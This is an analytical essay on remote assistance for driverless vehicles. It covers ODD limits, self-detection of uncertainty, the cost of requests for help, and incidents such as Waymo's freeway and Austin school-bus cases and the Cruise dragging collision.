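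May Mobility describes a similar practice in commercial use. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company says the vehicle itself can propose choices that go beyond its "pre-approved driving behavior", but does not define that phrase. A U-turn on a street where the vehicle drives every day, for example, might lack advance approval but still be within the ODD. May Mobility's practice may therefore involve relaxing rules without changing the ODD.

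Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023) gives the example of a car that might stop and need help because its path crosses a lane divider. It also states that the car will reject suggested manoeuvres that break driving rules, such as mounting a kerb or cutting across a parking lot. These statements are consistent only if a person can lift some rules but not others. On that reading, Motional bars its cars from two kinds of area that Majstorović and Diermeyer's planner lets a vehicle use.

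A remote assistant's approval does not make a manoeuvre legal. Tener and Lanir consider a car stuck behind an animal on a road with a continuous line. They think it appropriate for the car to cross the line with the operator's permission, but they describe the crossing as illegal and leave open who would be liable for an accident. Majstorović and Diermeyer make the person responsible for legality and the vehicle responsible for safety. This division works in theory, but a crash in the oncoming lane would involve both responsibilities.

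Some traffic rules include their own exceptions. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. An ADS with that rule in its software might not need a remote assistant's permission to cross the line, only confirmation that the exception applies.

### When advice is enough and when someone has to drive

A company also has to decide whether advice will be enough when its vehicles get stuck, or whether someone will need to drive them remotely. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that companies should base this choice on the ODD and the situations within it. They think companies too often choose remote assistance because it is easier to build and to connect to an existing ADS.

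The paper examines the ODD of a Level 4 truck that travels between freight hubs, mostly on highways but with short stretches on ordinary streets. It divides the driving environment into six layers taken from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated vehicles.

| Layer | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Road conditions | Can resolve a local problem, but not a long gap in lane markings | Can cover the whole stretch |
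| Signs, lights and other infrastructure | Can interpret them once the truck has stopped; usually enough at toll and weigh stations | Can take over before or after a stop |
| Temporary changes, such as roadworks | Can guide the truck through after a stop | Better suited |
| Moving objects | Little help | Little help, except with choices such as changing lane |
| Weather and visibility | Useful for changing the route | Can partly compensate for poor visibility |
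| Communication | Tolerates a weaker connection | Needs a fast, stable connection |

Hans and Walter conclude that remote driving suits situations that demand a lot of driving, while remote assistance suits occasional, strategic decisions. They also conclude that the ADS must resolve most problems involving moving objects without remote help, since there is usually too little time for a handover.

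They also write that remote assistance at best returns the ADS to its "base performance", whereas remote driving temporarily improves on it. This is true of driving skill, since an ADS that steers badly in roadworks still steers badly after someone has explained the signs. But the truck may now get through roadworks where it would have remained stuck, so advice can help the ADS resolve more situations without improving how well it drives.

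Much of the comparison depends on their assumption that a vehicle must stop before a remote assistant can help. The J3016 definition does not require this, and an assistant could answer a request sent early enough while the vehicle is still moving. But the assumption has some support in practice. Motional told Senator Markey that its interactions typically take place while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly.

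Hans and Walter reasoned through a single use case and did not drive a truck or measure how either method performed, yet they describe their hypotheses as confirmed. Hans also works for Vay, which sells remote driving. Their point about long stretches is still convincing, because a remote assistant could explain one missing lane marking, but five miles of missing markings would require such steady advice that the person would be close to driving.

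### An ODD based on the ability to stop

Brettin and colleagues set a different limit on remote help, based on the danger of losing the connection where the ADS was not designed to drive. A vehicle that loses its connection there enters what they call an "undefined state", because nobody has designed a system to stop it safely in those conditions.

One proposal is to define a separate operational design domain (ODD) for teleoperation, covering both remote assistance and remote driving. It could extend beyond the automated driving system's own ODD, but only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and reach an adequate minimal risk condition without a connection.

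In one example, the ADS can drive on a highway in dry weather but not in rain. A person can operate the vehicle remotely in rain because the vehicle can still bring itself to a low-risk stop on a wet road, which it cannot do in snow. The authorities might therefore permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter, even if the remote person could easily drive in snow.

Their heading "No ODD extension possible" overstates the result, since their diagram shows the teleoperation ODD extending past the ODD of the ADS. They rule out only the claim that remote help can take a vehicle everywhere its software cannot go. They allow that driving beyond the limit might be justified in an emergency, such as a rescue during a natural disaster.

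The advantage of their approach is that safety no longer depends on a perfect connection, which no company can guarantee because it does not control the mobile network. The difficulty is then in building the system that stops the vehicle. Brettin and colleagues suggest a dedicated system for this, although ISO's standard on the manoeuvre assigns that job to the ADS. They acknowledge that a vehicle with such a system would be Level 4. Stopping safely in roadworks is still easier than driving through them, so a manufacturer might achieve that first.

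The form of the advice affects how much a lost connection matters. A robotaxi that receives permission for the whole manoeuvre before it pulls out to pass a delivery truck can finish without a connection, which is usually better than stopping in the oncoming lane. A car that receives its path through long roadworks in short pieces may run out of guidance between two rows of cones. Its manufacturer would have to show that every point where the guidance could end is an acceptable place to stop.

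Brettin and colleagues propose a concept but report no experiment showing how far an actual vehicle's teleoperation ODD would reach. Hans also co-wrote the paper, but the proposal restricts remote driving as much as it restricts assistance, so it does not obviously favour Vay's business.

### Has anyone validated the vehicle there?

Validation means collecting evidence, through tests and analysis, that a system is safe under stated conditions. If advice takes a vehicle outside those conditions, the evidence no longer applies. The onboard check does not remove this problem, because it is part of the same ADS and may also be unreliable there.

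Shi and colleagues support this objection. In their framework, an ADS can avoid collisions reliably only within its ODD, so they consider continuous remote monitoring mandatory when a remote assistant directs a vehicle outside it. This would be a large change for a company whose staff answer a request and then return to a common pool. The person monitoring would also need enough time to prevent a crash, which is doubtful over a delayed video link.

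Shi and colleagues describe a vehicle as outside its ODD when advice leads it into an unfamiliar area that it would not have entered using only its own information. This boundary is questionable because, read broadly, it covers nearly every case in which advice makes a difference, including J3016's example of an empty bag on an ordinary street. A better test would be whether the advice changes anything that collision avoidance depends on. A vehicle permitted to cross a line can still detect oncoming cars, but an instruction to ignore an object may interfere with collision avoidance.

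In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman lists deciding when to break normal traffic rules, for instance by entering an opposing lane, among the life-and-death decisions that companies delegate to remote assistants. He rejects this sharing of responsibility and argues that either the computer or a qualified human driver should be fully in charge at any moment. If the computer cannot handle a situation, it should hand over to a human driver, and if remote driving is not feasible, the vehicle needs a driver on board.

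He also doubts that good sensors are enough to protect a vehicle from bad advice. A Cruise robotaxi hit a city bus even though its lidar had detected the bus, apparently because software that relied on the cameras overrode the lidar data. That crash did not involve remote assistance, but it shows that a vehicle can detect an obstacle and still fail to act on it.

In reply, the companies point to the onboard check. Zoox adds in its letter that it has validated its ADS for all key functions of the driving task. Waymo states that it validates its ADS, including the refusal of unsafe path suggestions, "in every software release cycle". Waymo's answer addresses the objection most directly because it treats the refusal of bad advice as a function to test. How much it proves depends on the tests, since even many correct refusals on ordinary streets would be weak evidence that the ADS would refuse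 bad advice in a private driveway.

Aurora's rule is that a truck must not become unsafe because a remote assistant fails to answer. This protects a truck that is waiting for advice, but not one that has accepted advice and entered an area it would otherwise have avoided.

A stronger reply is to validate the exceptions. If a manufacturer decides in advance that a person may authorise crossing a solid line, it can test that manoeuvre with oncoming cars, hidden cyclists, mistaken approvals and lost connections. It could then declare an ODD that includes the manoeuvre on condition that a person approves it.

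Guidance works best when the remote assistant chooses from a short list of options. A manufacturer cannot test every path that an assistant might draw freely, but it can limit where such paths may go, how fast the vehicle follows them and how far it travels before checking again. Low speed makes a crash less severe and shortens the stopping distance, but a car at walking pace can still run over someone its sensors have missed.

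The objection is therefore weak when the vehicle crosses a solid line on a familiar street. The ADS already has to judge the speed of oncoming cars whenever it turns left across their lane, and the manufacturer can test how the two manoeuvres differ. The objection is much stronger for pavements and building sites, and for weather in which the sensors perform badly. In those conditions, a manufacturer would need new evidence before relying on the ADS to catch a remote assistant's mistakes.

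### Failed sensors and missing skills

A remote assistant usually sees the road through the vehicle's own equipment, so if mud covers the front camera, the assistant and the software both lose that view. Motional mentions a blocked sensor as one reason a car may be unsure how to proceed. A person might recognise the mud sooner than the software does, but still could not see the road through that camera.

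A remote assistant cannot make up for the failure of an essential sensor, even if the cameras still work. Suppose a robotaxi loses its lidar and can no longer measure distances reliably. The assistant looks at the video and correctly reports that the road is clear. At 20 mph, the car travels nearly nine metres every second. If a cyclist emerges from a side street two seconds later, that report is out of date, and the ADS may not detect the cyclist in time. To replace the sensor, the assistant would have to watch continuously and respond at once, which would make them part of the driving system.

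Advice can still be useful after some sensors fail. A remote assistant might point out a lay-by that the ADS has not recognised as a stopping place, if the ADS can reach it safely in a short, slow manoeuvre with what still works. If it can't, the ADS should stop without waiting for an answer.

A lack of driving skill is harder to make up for with guidance, because much of that skill consists of small corrections. A driver on snow feels the car begin to slide and eases off the accelerator within a fraction of a second. The instruction "Drive gently" might lead a planner to choose a lower speed, but it cannot give the controller a way to respond when the tyres lose their grip. Shi and colleagues would place this fault in the acting stage, and a person who sent corrections at that stage would be driving remotely.

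A remote assistant can sometimes help a vehicle avoid situations it cannot handle. Hans and Walter cite rerouting before bad weather arrives as an example of what remote assistance does well. A truck that cannot drive in snow can take a longer valley road if the assistant suggests it before the truck reaches the pass.

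## When the vehicle does not recognise that it needs help

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program driverless cars to stop and ask for help when they are unsure what to do. If a car misreads a scene but detects no uncertainty, it sends no request, and a remote assistant who would have spotted the mistake never sees the scene. The ADS therefore has to interpret the road scene and estimate how reliable that interpretation is.

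### How an ADS can detect its own limits

The simplest detector is an ODD monitor, which compares measured conditions with the limits the manufacturer has declared. Satellite positioning shows whether the car is inside its service area, a clock and a light sensor show whether it is dark, and a rain sensor shows how hard it is raining. The monitor works well for any condition that a sensor can measure or a map can record, but it will miss a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago unless someone has told the company.

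The software estimates its own uncertainty. A neural network that classifies a lane as open also produces a confidence score, such as 0.97, which is useful only if about 97% of the judgements with that score are correct. These scores are often too high. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that one network, which sorted small photographs into 100 categories, had an average gap of about 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Rescaling all its scores by a single constant cut the gap to little more than one point.

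That repair depends on the new images resembling the ones used to choose the constant. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods on increasingly distorted data and found that good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict calibration on the distorted data. Ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately on the same task, performed best in most of their tests. Disagreement among the networks is a sign of doubt, but networks that learned from the same recordings can agree on a wrong answer.

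A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far a scene differs from the training data, regardless of the label the classifier gives it. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is a public test of such detectors. One of its datasets, RoadAnomaly21, has 100 test images of things that driving datasets rarely include, such as animals on the road. Researchers usually set each detector to catch 95% of the pixels that belong to strange objects, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. This false alarm rate was 72% when the classifier's own confidence was used as the detector. A network trained to be uncertain about unfamiliar objects reduced it to 15%, and by 2023 a method called RbA had reached about 5%.

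This is rapid progress, but the figures describe pixels in still images. Five per cent of a two-megapixel image is 100,000 pixels, so an ADS needs further rules to decide which flagged patches justify a request. The missed 5% could be the edges of many objects, which hardly matters, or the whole of a few. A detector of this kind responds to unfamiliar objects, so it is unlikely to flag a familiar one, such as a traffic cone, whose meaning the ADS has got wrong.

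Lack of progress is the crudest signal and in some ways the most dependable. If a car has stood still for 30 seconds with no red light ahead, it probably needs help, and a timer can detect this without identifying the cause. However, the timer only catches cars that have stopped, so it would miss one driving at speed along a closed lane.

### When a request is worth its cost

Even a perfect estimate of doubt would leave open how much doubt justifies a request. Let *p* be the chance that the vehicle makes an error if it acts alone, *q* the chance that the remote assistant does, *C* the cost of an error, and *a* the cost of asking, including the delay and the person's time. Acting alone costs *pC* on average, and asking costs *qC* + *a*. The vehicle should therefore ask when

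(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *a*.

Suppose an error costs *C* = 10,000, a request costs *a* = 5, and the remote assistant is wrong once in 2,000 answers, so *q* = 0.0005. The threshold is then *p* = *a*/*C* + *q* = 0.001, which means the vehicle should ask whenever its chance of error is above one in a thousand.

The vehicle has to apply the rule to its estimate of *p*, because it has no access to the true value. The table shows what happens when the estimate matches the true value and when it does not.

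| True *p* | Vehicle's estimate | Does it ask? | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | No | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | Yes, needlessly | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | No | 500 |

The vehicle in the last row never asks for help, so its expected cost is 500 rather than the 10 it would be if it asked. Lowering the cost of a request would not change this, because even if requests were free, the threshold would fall only to *q*, which at 0.0005 is five times the vehicle's estimate.

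In this example, a needless request wastes 9 and a missed one wastes 490, so a company should accept up to 54 needless requests to avoid one missed request, at least until the volume begins to delay answers for other cars. Needless requests may also be hard to count. Waymo argued in a filing to California's utilities commission that, without expert review of each stoppage, nobody can be certain in every case that a car needed the assistance it received.

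Average error rates will not reveal an overconfident vehicle either. If the true *p* is 0.05 in ten of 100,000 scenes and 0.0001 in the rest, the expected number of errors is about 10.5. A vehicle that estimates 0.0001 every time would predict 10 errors and appear very well calibrated, but it would not ask for help in any of the ten scenes where asking was worthwhile. A company has to look for those scenes deliberately, for instance by testing the ADS on recordings of closures and crashes.

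The penalty for asking, *a*, also depends on what the car is doing. It may be close to zero for a car standing at the kerb. On a freeway, the car must either slow down among fast traffic or keep driving while it waits for an answer. If that raises *a* to 100, the threshold rises to 0.0105, and the car should ask less readily even though its mistakes there may be worse.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in 2026. The company described the first 13 cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane.

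Waymo said that the ADS failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If it failed to recognise the zone, the cones would not have prompted it to request help. If it gave too much weight to other hazards, it may have detected the cones and still calculated that driving between them was safer. An uncertainty estimate that covered only cone detection would not have flagged that decision.

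One passenger's account fits the problem of priorities better. *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026) reports that the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. Being unable to merge out of a closing lane is a good reason to request help, but at 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second and may reach the cones before anyone can read the request.

Someone may already have been connected to that car. According to SFist (2026), the passenger posted a second video showing that a remote operator had taken over before the car entered the zone. In the passenger's own words, quoted by Guessing Headlights, "a remote operator or something came on board" and told the couple to keep their seatbelts on. This description is vaguer and could refer to a member of the rider support team, or even a recorded message. It does not establish that the ADS requested assistance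 or that anyone gave it guidance.

For the other 12 cars, Waymo's recall report describes no request. It mentions remote assistance only as part of the remedy, which included operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car is inside a freeway construction zone. This could get a car out sooner, but it comes after the mistake. Other parts of the remedy address the mistake itself. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down then is sensible because it limits the harm from a wrong guess and leaves more time for an answer. Waymo also improved how it identifies closures planned in advance, which does not depend on the car detecting a problem.

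All 3,871 affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June, and passengers in Phoenix could take freeway rides again from 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Closed-lane incidents then resumed, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The last three happened after Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

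On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the Route 101 events had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

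Press statements from the department and the company mention no request for assistance on either day, but some cars may have asked for help and received no useful answer in time. Failure to recognise a closure is the simpler explanation, and Waymo had given it for many of the spring cases. The department told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the new incidents followed corrective actions taken after those of May. Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Adding remote staff would not satisfy that condition. In late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

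NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on Waymo's flood recall, describes a different failure, in which the ADS detected a possible hazard but did not respond strongly enough. On faster roads, the cars could detect a flooded lane, identify it as potentially impassable, and slow down without stopping.

The other recall of November 2026 involved a Waymo car that was following a police officer's directions at an intersection. Something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, Claims Journal reports. An officer hidden from view is probably still there, so an ADS could treat the loss of such a signal as a reason to stay where it is and request help, even when everything it can still detect looks normal.

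### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and stopped. It then drove forward again at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath.

Cruise explained in its recall report the following month that the ADS had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. Pulling over caused much of the harm in this case, although it is often the right response to a minor knock because a car stopped in a live lane risks a second crash.

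A technical review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent found that a camera on the car's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The ADS briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A remote assistant with the same view might have recognised them.

The car did contact Cruise's remote assistance centre. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the company's response, it sent a three-second video that showed the impact but not the dragging. Yet the ADS did not make its next movement depend on an answer. A person cannot prevent a manoeuvre that the car is already carrying out, so in practice this contact was a notification of a crash. (In Austin, a Waymo car beside a stopped school bus did ask and wait, but received a wrong answer.)

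The decision rule suggests a remedy that does not require an estimate of doubt. After a collision, a stationary car can ask for help with little disadvantage, whereas driving over an injured person could kill them. If *C* is 10 million and *a* is 5, a difference of only one in two million between *p* and *q* is enough to make the request worthwhile. A company could therefore forbid its cars to move after any impact with a possible pedestrian until someone has checked the camera images. The rule would need an exception for immediate dangers such as a fire or an approaching train.

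The ADS still has to detect the event that sets off a fixed trigger of this kind. But it is much easier to detect that something hit the car than that a person is under it, and the ADS does not have to recognise that its own interpretation may be wrong. A similar trigger on a freeway might be a line of cones on the wrong side of the car, or an empty lane beside several full ones.

### Watching all the time

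A company could have people watch its cars continuously instead of waiting for the cars to request help. Shi and colleagues consider this mandatory when advice takes a vehicle outside its ODD, and the freeway cases suggest it could be useful more widely. The passenger in the May incident saw signs, lights and cones, and someone watching the same road on a screen would probably have recognised the closure too.

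A remote watcher may recognise the problem too late. If a watcher needs three seconds to understand the scene and press a button, a car at 65 mph travels another 87 metres, even without any delay in the connection. That would often be too late to keep the car out of the closed lane, though not too late to slow it before it reached the workers. Stopping it at once could also be dangerous, because a lorry may be close behind. A watcher has a better chance of acting in time on city streets, where speeds are lower, and the best chance when the car has already stopped. In the Cruise collision, someone already watching would have had only moments to stop the car from moving again.

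The larger difficulty is that people are bad at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half-hour, according to results he published in 1948.

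People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are not tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Entries into construction zones are far rarer than one in a hundred. According to SFist, Waymo told reporters in May that its cars safely navigate such zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would pass through about 380,000 zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 13 entries would be roughly one in 29,000. The proportion on freeways alone must be higher, since the daily figure presumably includes city streets. A person who watched cars pass through 50 zones a shift would see one entry about every 585 shifts,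 or more than two years of full-time work.

Laboratory results do not transfer exactly to an operations centre. A moving video of a car heading for a row of cones attracts more attention than a still image of a cluttered bag, and a trained employee has more at stake than a volunteer. Companies can also show watchers rare events more often. Airport security systems add images of fictitious weapons to the scans of real bags, and an operations centre could similarly mix recordings of past incidents into its live video. That would keep watchers in practice and let the company measure how many events they miss.

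In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had put an employee behind the wheel to catch this kind of failure, but the employee was looking at a phone. The employee was in the car, with a brake pedal and no communication delay, which are advantages a remote watcher would not have.

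Human supervision can work better when it is temporary and covers a known weakness. Potter reports that Waymo kept testing on freeways after the November ban, with trained specialists behind the wheel. These specialists know what kind of mistake to expect and can steer as soon as they see it.

Watching the fleet as a whole takes less human attention than watching each car. Five Waymo cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. If several of them entered the same zone one after another, a person or program that noticed the first could have kept the rest out by closing that stretch of road to the fleet, although the first car would still have entered without asking for help.

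## When the remote assistant is wrong

Remote assistants often decide within seconds how to answer a vehicle's request, and some of their answers will be wrong. The companies don't deny this, but they argue that such mistakes do little harm because the ADS checks guidance before acting on it.

### The onboard-check argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A remote assistant gives only information or advice, and the ADS stays in control.
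2. Before acting, the ADS compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment.
3. This onboard check stops any advice that would be dangerous.
4. A remote assistant's mistake therefore cannot make the vehicle drive unsafely.

According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies gave assurances of this kind. An Aurora truck acts on a suggestion, Interiano wrote, "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Motional's cars will not drive into an object in their path "regardless of an RVA suggestion" (RVA is its name for remote assistance). Nuro wrote that it designed its system to "override remote assistant inputs that could create a risk to safety". Waymo was more careful, writing that its ADS can reject any suggestion, but it promised refusal only for "path suggestions that are unsafe".

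The senator also asked for details of every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional replied that it has had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, Aurora repeated that its staff only advise, and Tesla did not address the question in its letter. The letters contain very little evidence of how often the third premise has failed.

Some mistakes do turn out as the argument predicts. techyes' *Waymo driverless stuck traffic roadside assistance video* describes a car that was due to turn right into a street where cones blocked the lane. Waymo admitted that a remote specialist had "provided incorrect guidance", and a roadside team had to finish the trip. The mistake delayed the passenger, but the car did not crash.

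### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up pupils in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. The road has no central divider, and Texas law required traffic to wait. The weather was clear and the road dry.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what followed. An empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car, still stationary, sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, then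 answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB's own account does not link the two, and it does not describe what the assistant could see or how long the answer took. Investigators had not determined the probable cause when they published the account in March. The three cars may have briefly hidden the side of the bus, since they were in the lane between the bus and the Waymo car.

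Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American licence and whether a slow connection caused the error. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain it. Delay probably didn't cause it either, because the stop arms were out the whole time and even a slightly old picture would have shown them.

The first two premises may have been true that morning. The assistant's "No" was only advice, and the ADS may well have compared it with its sensor data. But the car made an illegal and dangerous manoeuvre based on a wrong answer, so the third premise is not always true.

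### The recall and later incidents

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses since the previous autumn, and the company traced those cases to its software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the ADS is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a bus drove on because the ADS calculated that they were blocking it.

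Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered the fix sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts.

In a November letter now in NHTSA's investigation file, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for theirs. In one case a student was still in the road. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Five more in roughly eight weeks, including the winter holidays, is a lower rate than before. Talk1370's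 *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes a further case on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. That alone is weak evidence that the fix failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while most of a school year followed the update. Comparing incident rates before and after the update would require the total number of incidents, which Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked as confidential.

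Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. At the winter's rate, its vehicles would have committed around a dozen violations in Austin alone over that period's roughly 20 school weeks. If Waymo's statement is true, the improvement is probably real, at least where someone would notice a violation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

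The update addressed a different fault from the one in the January incident. It made the ADS rank waiting for a school bus above getting out of its way. On 12 January the car did wait, until a remote assistant wrongly told it, in effect, that there was nothing to wait for. An ADS that ranks its rules correctly will still pass the bus if it has the facts wrong. The number of later incidents that involved a remote assistant is not public, and this may be the only one.

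### Why an answer is harder to check than a path

An onboard check is of little use against a wrong answer when the ADS could not settle the question itself, as with the colour of a traffic light. The Austin question may have been different, because Waymo's cars also send questions when they could confidently proceed. If the car had confidently and correctly classified the signals as active, it had grounds to reject the "No" but did not use them.

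Even an uncertain ADS need not treat an answer as final. Suppose it puts the chance that the signals are active at 60%, and remote assistants get such questions wrong once in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%.

The answer is very probably right, but passing a school bus can kill a child, while waiting does little harm. If a wrongful pass does 10,000 units of harm on average and waiting does 5, the car should go only when the chance that the answer is wrong is below 0.05%. The chance here is 1.5%, thirty times that limit. The figures are invented, but the gap is wide enough that the car should still wait under most reasonable figures.

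### What collision avoidance leaves uncovered

A company can reply that the rest of the ADS still works when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. Waymo wrote in its recall report on the earlier incidents that the sensors for detecting people "remained fully functional" as the cars drove past. If a child had walked in front of the car in Austin, the car would probably have braked.

This protection makes a wrong answer to a stopped robotaxi less dangerous than the same mistake by a distracted driver, but it works best for people the sensors can already detect. The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus because children come out from behind it without warning. A car that pulls away gently, at 2 metres per second squared, reaches 20 mph after 20 metres. If a child then appears 5 metres ahead and the brakes take half a second to act, the car travels 4.5 metres before it starts to slow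 and hits the child at nearly 19 mph.

According to Waymo, as reported by Shepardson, the car in the Santa Monica collision detected the girl immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it struck her. Hard braking probably spared her a serious injury, but the car would not have hit her if it had been standing still.

Collision avoidance also does not control what other people do. In Koopman's red-light example, the moped rider lost control when the car entered the junction. In Austin, another driver followed the Waymo car past the bus, perhaps taking its departure to mean that the wait was over.

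### When two judgements are better than one

The argument for onboard checks relies on the idea that a dangerous manoeuvre requires both the remote assistant and the software to be wrong. Whether the two together are much safer than either alone depends on how the system combines their judgements and on whether they tend to be wrong in the same situations.

Suppose that in 10,000 encounters with school buses whose signals are active, the ADS and the remote assistant each wrongly judge the signals to be off 100 times. If their errors are independent, the assistant is wrong in 1% of the ADS's 100 failures, or one case. If the scenes the ADS misjudges are also hard for people, the assistant might be wrong in 30 of the 100. The table counts how often the car wrongly passes under each assumption, and the assistant's overall error rate is the same in both columns.

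| Rule for passing the bus | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS decides alone | 100 | 100 |
| The remote assistant's answer settles it | 100 | 100 |
| The car passes only if both judge the signals to be off | 1 | 30 |

Under the rule in the second row, having two judgements doesn't help, because only one of them counts. The Austin car behaved as though it followed that rule. The error rate in the third row is far lower, but because the errors are correlated, it is thirty times higher than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

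The errors of the ADS and the remote assistant are likely to be correlated, because both rely on the same cameras, and glare or a passing lorry spoils the view for both. The ADS also selects the scenes it sends, so a remote assistant sees unusually difficult ones. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar effect in software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had programmers at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran a million tests. Several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

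Requiring the car and its remote assistant to agree also makes the car wait needlessly more often. If each wrongly finds active signals on 2% of buses whose signals are off, the car will wait needlessly at almost 4% of them. Koopman argues for assessing whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. In their letters, the companies describe the qualities of each but say little about how often both are wrong.

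### What leads people to wrong answers

Psychologists have studied several influences that were, or may have been, present in Austin. Their experiments used other tasks and mostly untrained volunteers, so they suggest possible causes of remote assistants' errors but don't provide error rates.

The wording of a question can change the answer. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. Students who were asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 mph on average, while those asked about cars that "contacted" each other estimated 31.8 mph. Remote assistants have an advantage over those students because they can look at the scene again.

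A prompt that recommends an action may influence a remote assistant more than one that doesn't. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid was wrong, participants often followed it even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it. This matters most for companies such as Motional, whose cars send a proposed plan for approval. The proposal itself could lead the assistant to approve a mistaken plan.

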